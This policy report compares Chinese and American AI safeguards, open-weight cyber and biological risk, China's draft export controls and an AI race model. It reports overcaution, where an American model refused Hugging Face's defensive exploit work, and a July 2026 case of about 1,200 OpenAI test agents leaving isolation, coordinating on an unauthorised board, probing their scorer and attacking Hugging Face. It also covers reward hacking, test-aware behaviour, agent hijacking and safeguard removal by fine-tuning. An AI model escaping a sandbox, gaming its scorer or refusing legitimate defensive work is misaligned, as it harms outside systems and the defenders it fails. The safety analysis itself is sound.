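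UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, reported a similar weakness in Moonshot's model a week after its launch. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one exercise, the testers told models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

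The network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the models their initial access. Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the best American models at developing exploits. In 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so in about 20 on average. Kimi K3's limited skill reduces the harm its weak safeguards would allow, but a more capable successor with the same safeguards would be more dangerous.

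The Kimi K3 assessment tested American models with the companies' filters switched off, to measure what the models could do at their best. It therefore does not show that American models would have refused the same tasks.

Refusing to write exploits can also do harm, because security staff write them to find out how serious a flaw is. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, it turned to GLM-5.2 because an American model had refused to help. A developer that wants to serve defenders and turn away attackers can check who its customers are when they use its own servers, but not when they download the weights.

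### What Chinese testers have found

Chinese institutes have found serious weaknesses too. In July 2025 CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, published test results for 15 open coding models. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT rated two of the 15 models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

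The detailed figures, which AI Safety in China summarised, are worse than the ratings suggest. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. The safeguards were weak, but CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its figures can't establish whether American safeguards were stronger.

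CAICT also reported, according to ChinAI, that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT didn't name the model, and it usually doesn't. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. A company that expects to do badly may not register.

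The most useful Chinese source for comparing countries is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which started with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which reflects, for example, how often it refuses harmful questions. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so it rises with capability and falls as safeguards improve. A model that knows almost no virology can therefore have a low index for biological risk even if it answers every harmful question.

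In the first round, for the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models had consistently low risk indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier on biology. But loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 kinds of jailbreak, where higher scores mean stronger safeguards.

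These results affect how to interpret CAISI's safeguard tests, in which all the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The apparent gap between the two countries may be largely a gap between two unusually careful companies and many others. For example, only 15 percent of all the models in Concordia AI's first round refused more than 80 percent of the harmful questions on one biology test.

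In its first-quarter update, published in May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference, then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings can both be true because a model's risk index rises if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve. The change of version could also account for part of the jump, so the increase does not establish that the models became several times more dangerous in a few months.

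AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk evaluations alongside the framework it released with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses yellow and red lines to divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green-zone models as usual and keep monitoring them.

The laboratory applied this scheme to recent frontier models in seven areas:

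- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

It found models in the green and yellow zones but none in the red. This is mildly reassuring, but the zones depend on the thresholds the laboratory sets, and a model can be in the green zone because it lacks skill rather than because it has good safeguards. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds practical ways to reduce the risks. It follows what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve at the same pace as capability, as on a 45-degree line.

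Conclusions about models' limits go out of date quickly. In late 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models on more realistic cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. No model got past real defences such as firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a whole simulated network, though the network was undefended.

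### Do the testers have an interest in the result?

Critics can question CAISI's political neutrality because it is part of the Commerce Department and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A senior Chinese regulator later complained of misleading foreign tests of Chinese models.

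CAISI's results are less one-sided than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. The bigger problem is that it tests downloaded Chinese models against American ones with all their filters. This is reasonable if the question is what users receive, but it makes Chinese developers look less skilled than they may be.

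Chinese testers have their own conflicts of interest. The ministry that oversees CAICT also promotes the AI industry, which may help explain why CAICT withholds the names of models that do badly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models. Concordia AI works on AI safety and co-wrote the laboratory's framework, so it may be inclined to stress the risks, but its comparisons are not designed to make either country look good.

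Developers have the strongest reason to present their own models favorably. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it level with one released eight months earlier. There was less to compare on safeguards, because Zhipu reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

The most trustworthy finding is therefore that Chinese models could be too helpful to attackers, because testers with opposite interests agree on it. CAICT reached the same conclusion as CAISI, though it had no obvious reason to make Alibaba's or Zhipu's models look dangerous. The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI and Concordia AI both found poor safeguards, but CAICT's long safety report of November 2025 did not discuss biological weapons.

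### What the companies promise and do

The main Chinese promises are the safety commitments that 17 companies made in December 2024. China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted these commitments alongside TC260's framework. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek signed the first version but was missing from the second round in 2025.

Published safety policies would let outsiders check more of a company's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The three Chinese companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit have not published one. A company without a published policy can still have good safeguards, but customers and foreign governments have to take its word for it.

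Some Chinese companies took more practical steps in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance set up a new safety department, Moonshot began to curb the use of Kimi for offensive cyber work, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer see how early users behave before giving everyone access. DeepSeek also worked on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly.

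Moonshot's change is the most relevant to misuse, because it addresses the weakness that UK AISI and CAISI found in July. Their report and Chinese officials' growing concern about cyberattacks may both have encouraged it. New tests like those Kimi K3 failed would show whether the limits work. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether ByteDance's safety department can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to sell, and the department matters only if it can.

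The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, graded nine AI companies in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers assessed them on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. The reviewers relied largely on public information, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a worse grade than it deserves. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which includes preventing a very capable system from escaping human control. Being better at refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't mean that American companies are ready for the most serious risks.

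### Is the gap one of skill, effort, cost or regulation?

Chinese developers appear to have the basic skill needed to make their models refuse requests. Their models reliably refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Attacks are harder to recognise when each step looks like ordinary programming. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate filters to help catch these attacks, and Chinese companies may have less experience building such filters.

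Cost probably explains part of the difference. A filter that checks every conversation uses compute, and Chinese companies have few chips to spare. They also compete on price, and a company whose model refuses too often may lose customers. But cost can't explain why so few companies publish safety results. Any company that can train a frontier model could easily afford to run CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests, which has only 30 questions.

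Regulation affects what companies work on, because a startup with a handful of safety staff will naturally start with the tests it has to pass. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group examined the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers, found sensitive content in 6 percent of cases, and classed this as a new type of security risk.

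The rules require much less of companies in testing their own models against attacks. ChinAI, citing an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, reports that Chinese rules do not require frontier developers to do regular red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses). The rules rely mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and on prompt reports to the government. But missing rules don't fully explain the weaker safeguards either, since OpenAI and Anthropic built better ones before any American law required them.

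Effort therefore seems the best explanation, with regulation directing much of it towards political content and a shortage of compute making the rest harder. If this is right, Chinese safeguards could improve quickly once regulators or large customers ask for better ones, because developers already know how to train a model to refuse. The contrast between R1 in January 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026 supports this only weakly, because the models come from different companies and faced different tests. A better check would be to run CAISI's 2026 tests on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's next models, both as downloads and on the companies' own services.

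## What follows when powerful Chinese models can be downloaded by anyone?

When criminals misuse a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can notice the requests, close the accounts, improve the filters or withdraw the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. People can pass the copy on, and the developer can't see what they do with it. For models with dangerous abilities, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

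The only safeguards that come with the weights are those the model learned in training, and users can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An attacker who has done this no longer needs a jailbreak. Refusal scores therefore show how well a model resists casual users, but not what a skilled user could get from it.

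Large models need expensive hardware, but criminals can rent it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for Zhipu's latest model at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a Zhipu engineer's view that publishing the weights of such models changes little, because few people have enough compute to threaten China with them, and the United States, which does, has better models of its own. But a criminal gang could do harm without being able to threaten China. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

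### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

A July 2026 study by UK AISI gives the best estimate of how soon downloadable models catch up with closed ones on cyberattacks. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest would need a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

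In UK AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 trailed by almost seven months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by more, but UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

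Attackers already use downloadable Chinese models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). In August, researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That attack may not have involved a Chinese model, because an open-source agent can run on a model from any country.

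The evidence that downloadable Chinese models add to the danger from cyberattacks is fairly strong, because government testers have measured the models' hacking abilities and criminals have used the models in attacks. It is less clear how much extra damage has resulted, because some of these attackers might have managed with older tools or a closed model.

### Did the abilities of April 2026 arrive on schedule?

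In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open models lag by four to seven months, downloadable models with the same abilities should appear between August and November. However, UK AISI warned that its estimate of this lag did not predict whether open models would repeat these jumps.

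Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The model could occasionally complete a whole simulated attack, which was one of April's milestones, but it was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download from 28 August, came closer. Zhipu published its own test results on the *GLM-5.3* model page:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
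|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress in exploiting flaws in Chrome's engine) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed within six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched American models newer than April's at finding flaws in Zhipu's comparison, which suggests that it had caught up with April's models too. However, the CyberGym scores are so close that the test may no longer separate the best models. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) cautions that Zhipu's results are not an independent certification.

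The schedule was therefore about right for finding flaws, if Zhipu's figures are accurate. But by the end of November, probably no downloadable model could exploit them as well as April's best model. By then the lag also depended on what developers chose to release. Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson reported.

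### What defenders could do in the meantime

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the public but let selected organisations use it for defence. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than 10,000 critical flaws.

After someone finds a software flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix and every user has to install it. A hospital may put off an update for months because it can't risk interrupting a scanner. Zhipu reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, but only 53 were public by then, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Zhipu kept the others secret while it notified the projects. Two weeks later, anyone could download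 the model and look for the same flaws.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get the basics of security right and to use AI in their defences. For a small hospital, the basics include installing updates quickly and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. Four months is enough time to do this, but not to replace old equipment. A hospital also doesn't benefit much if only large companies get early access to the best closed models.

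### How strong is the evidence on biological weapons?

The evidence of added danger is weaker for biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If open models are a few months behind, some downloadable Chinese models may already do nearly as well on these tasks, and their safeguards would not stop a determined user.

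But nobody has shown that a downloadable Chinese model would make an attack substantially easier. UK AISI's lag study covered only cyberattacks, and the institute warned against applying its results to other abilities. CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's answers on biology were correct, and even a correct answer wouldn't provide the materials, equipment or practical skill needed to grow a pathogen. Testers can watch a model attack a simulated computer network, but they have no comparable way to observe a biological attack.

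Weak evidence of biological risk is a poor reason to release a model untested, because the worst biological attacks could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and nobody can take the weights back if the risk proves serious. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, and "soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do harm.

### What would be lost by restricting open weights

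Open weights have large benefits too. A clinic can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and the supplier can't alter or discontinue the clinic's copy. Researchers can study what happens inside the model, as UK AISI staff do in some of their safety work. Anyone with the hardware can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission. Foreign governments know as much as they do about GLM-5.2's weaknesses partly because Zhipu released its weights.

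The benefits are especially important for countries that cannot train large models. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, 30 of which offered the processors needed for AI. Countries that cannot train a large model can still download a finished one and adapt it to a local language. Singapore is much richer than most of these countries, but its national AI programme also built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

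Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe. People who lost access to open models might turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, where regulators would see even less. One smuggling network, he notes, moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. He also points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

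His argument is strongest for small and medium-sized models, which thousands of people have already copied. It is weaker for the next frontier model, because people can share its weights only if the developer releases them or someone steals them. The smuggling case shows how people evade controls on chips, but not what would happen if a company kept its weights private. OpenAI can block harmful fine-tuning on its own servers once it learns of the problem, but Zhipu can't do that for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

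Gomes would prefer controls built into the hardware. Chips would provide proof of what they were running, and unverified chips could do only a limited amount of computing. An international body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system. This approach could preserve more of the benefits than a ban, but it would take years to build, and he acknowledges that chips already in use are a problem.

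For now, developers can test a model before releasing it, warn the owners of vulnerable software and leave dangerous material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was cheap and effective, though not perfect. Removing it makes the model less capable of cyberattacks, whereas refusal training leaves the ability in the model, where someone can recover it.

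### Why Beijing supports open weights

The Chinese government has its own reasons to support openness. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries help with AI, and Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing is mainly offering them access to Chinese models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the standards that come with them.

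Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of compute, because developers around the world improve open models for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run the models offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier.

Some Chinese scholars nonetheless want limits. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic technology, but frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. Huang's proposal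 addresses the danger more directly, because a model's importance to the state doesn't reliably indicate how much it could help someone make such weapons.

These ideas were gaining support in government by the summer. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and in late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the idea of tiers to the public.

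### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first offered it only through its own services. The company said the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected and that it needed about two weeks to run more safety tests and strengthen protections. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

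Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect only Zhipu's own service. The licence requires certain companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Zhipu if their revenue exceeds a set amount. This gives Zhipu some control over large businesses, but a criminal would ignore the licence.

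The delay gave Zhipu time to warn organisations about flaws in their systems, and it set a useful precedent for other Chinese companies. But two weeks is short when defenders may need months. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, and Zhipu cannot recall any of these copies.

### What the export controls would restrict

The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry would ban the export of some and require licences for others. A model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

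- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the compute limit by late October, but ChinaTalk counted four with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 has cyber abilities, but at about 750 billion parameters, its size alone would not bring it under the controls. None of the three conditions measures danger directly. Read literally, the third could require a licence for a model because it was unusually safe.

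Other parts of the draft deal more directly with cyberattacks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ministry would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Technology that uses AI to find software flaws would need an export licence if it exceeded certain benchmarks. It is less clear how these entries would apply to a general model that can also do these things. The Chinese law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) suggests that it may matter whether developers designed a system mainly for sensitive uses. Akin lists no AI entry for models that could help with biological weapons, although the ministry would separately ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

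The effect on a covered model would depend on how people abroad get access to it:

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreigner uses the model through a website, an app or an online connection | Not restricted |
| The weights are already public | Exempt |
| A company publishes new weights | Automatic licence possible after registration |
| A Chinese company runs the model on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but an automatic licence is possible |
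| A Chinese company installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |

Publishing new weights is the most important case for safety because it can't be reversed. With an automatic licence, the ministry would learn what a company was about to release, but this would do little to prevent misuse unless officials also looked at test results. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

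Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. On 22 October, a CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account added that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The bans and licences were still only a proposal in early December (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026).

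The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from non-state actors and ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In ChinaTalk's view, the limits on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. The thresholds fit ChinaTalk's explanation better, while the ban on exporting malicious-code tools fits the ministry's.

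The draft may already have made companies more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model in the autumn without the weights. Ding and Anderson link this decision, and the reduced cyber abilities of other Chinese models, to the government's signals. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason. It had kept an earlier flagship, Qwen 3 Max, closed, and in January its managers and engineers reportedly disagreed over whether to publish weights in full or protect the income from selling access.

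## Could accidents and competition in China endanger other countries?

A Chinese model can also harm people abroad even if nobody misuses it and its developer has published nothing. An AI agent might break out of a test and damage computers in another country, or a company in a hurry might skip the test that would have revealed the danger. But the best-documented accident of 2026 happened at an American laboratory, and American companies face the same pressure to hurry.

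### How an agent could reach systems abroad

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to the outside world. Suppose a company in Hangzhou tells an agent to find flaws in a dummy network, but an engineer has left one internet connection open. While trying to finish its task, the agent may find the connection, take a password from one outside machine and use it to get into another. The owners of those machines could be in any country. Chinese developers also rent many of their best chips abroad, so the test might run on a server in another country.

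An agent in ordinary use can cause harm abroad without escaping, because its user has already connected it to the outside world. An assistant that handles a trading company's email can write to customers in 20 countries. If it misreads an instruction or an attacker hijacks it, it could send the company's files to all of them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why an agent might do something its developer never wanted. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. The trainer can see what a system did but usually can't tell why, so a system that behaved well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Frontier models can also often recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

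### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of this kind. OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

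According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Rendall and colleagues cite the METR and OpenAI reports and a UK AISI incident report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

The break-in shows that loss of control is a practical danger, and not only in China. The lack of a comparable Chinese case doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are safer, since it may only reflect that they have less compute for running hundreds of agents at once or publish less about their tests. If the usual lag of about seven months holds, Chinese companies will be testing agents with similar skills in early 2027, or somewhat later if OpenAI was using unreleased models.

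There is little sign that Chinese AI companies are better prepared than foreign ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 grades for companies' readiness to manage extreme risks from future AI. Zhipu and DeepSeek scored zero, though even the best company, Anthropic, got only a D. Graylin and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. A laboratory with that attitude may not carefully check the sandbox meant to contain its models if no rule requires it to.

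### What OpenClaw taught Chinese officials

Chinese agencies issued their own warnings about AI agents when OpenClaw spread in early 2026. The national computer emergency centre said that attackers could hijack OpenClaw through web pages and make it leak data. It also warned of malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and agents that misunderstood what their users wanted. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which said that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI.

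Most of these warnings concerned ordinary security flaws and the danger to OpenClaw's own users. Only the warning about misunderstood instructions comes close to loss of control. But the same weaknesses can hurt outsiders, because an attacker who hijacks a well-connected agent in Shenzhen can use it against a company in Manila. In early 2026, CAICT also tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they seldom produced harmful text, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. China's chatbot rules focus on what a model writes, but an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable.

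In November 2025, CAICT gave both self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control a medium-to-low ranking. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT considered each risk's severity and likelihood and how mature the technology was, and ranked data leaks from chatbots higher because they were already common. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

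The ranking was defensible for the risk of a self-aware machine in the distant future, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be self-aware or as capable as people at most tasks. CAICT's own method gives high priority to severe risks that are likely and present in current systems. There is now a good case for putting agents that escape from tests in that category. CAICT has since added loss of control to its benchmark, but Chinese leaders may still mean something else by the term. DigiChina's *Forum*, which collects experts' comments on Xi's July speech, cautions that his remarks don't clearly show concern about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

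### Why a warning might come late

If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and reached another country, officials there would want to know within hours. The company would first have to notice the escape and then decide that it was reportable. OpenAI, with far more staff and money than any Chinese startup, took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely cause. China's rules leave it unclear whether a company must report an agent leaving its sandbox before a network has been harmed, though a report at that stage would give others time to prepare.

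Finally, Chinese officials would have to pass the warning on. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed on could help, but only with incidents the Chinese government knows about. A company has reason to delay reporting an incident until it is sure, because it fears having its service suspended and local leaders fear a scandal. Meanwhile, the victims would see an attack from Chinese servers and might reasonably assume the Chinese state was behind it. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation as well as further damage.

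### A model of the race

Careful testing takes time, and developers may cut it short if they expect the delay to make them lose to a competitor. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

Several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

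If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the enmity and on the leader's advantage over the second team, *D*. The leader chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. In other words, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it.

Suppose *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so overtaking would be worth about 0.2 to the rival. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4 and the rival values that success at 0.5, so staying behind is also worth 0.2. The rival therefore gains nothing by taking more risk. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.4, while staying behind would be worth only 0.3. The rival would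 then cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

| Case | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Twice the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the model, halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so it can be used to argue either for reconciliation with China or for extending the United States' lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity, for example by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful.

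Each remedy can also undermine the other. If chip controls doubled the American lead to 0.4 but also caused resentment that doubled the enmity to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Sharing technology could reduce the enmity but also the lead. Nobody knows how to express a seven-month lead or the current hostility between Washington and Beijing in the model's units, so we can't use it to work out which effect would be larger.

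Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, and that knowing more about capabilities can increase it too. For two teams with the greatest possible enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 67 percent if both know all of them. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 83 percent. When capabilities are public, extra teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader.

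This seems to count against publishing test results that show how close Chinese and American models are. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither side can see whether the other is keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

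### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a company in third or tenth place can also lose control of an agent, so the model understates the danger from Chinese laboratories, which mostly trail the leaders. It also ignores everyone outside the race. Brazil or Indonesia would suffer in a global disaster despite having had no say in the leader's precautions.

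In the model, the lead is the gap between the two best teams, whatever their nationality. In practice, the leader's closest rival is usually another American company. Slowing China down would give OpenAI little room to be careful if Anthropic were only weeks behind. It might help if China were far enough behind that American companies felt confident agreeing to slow down together, but the model includes no such agreement.

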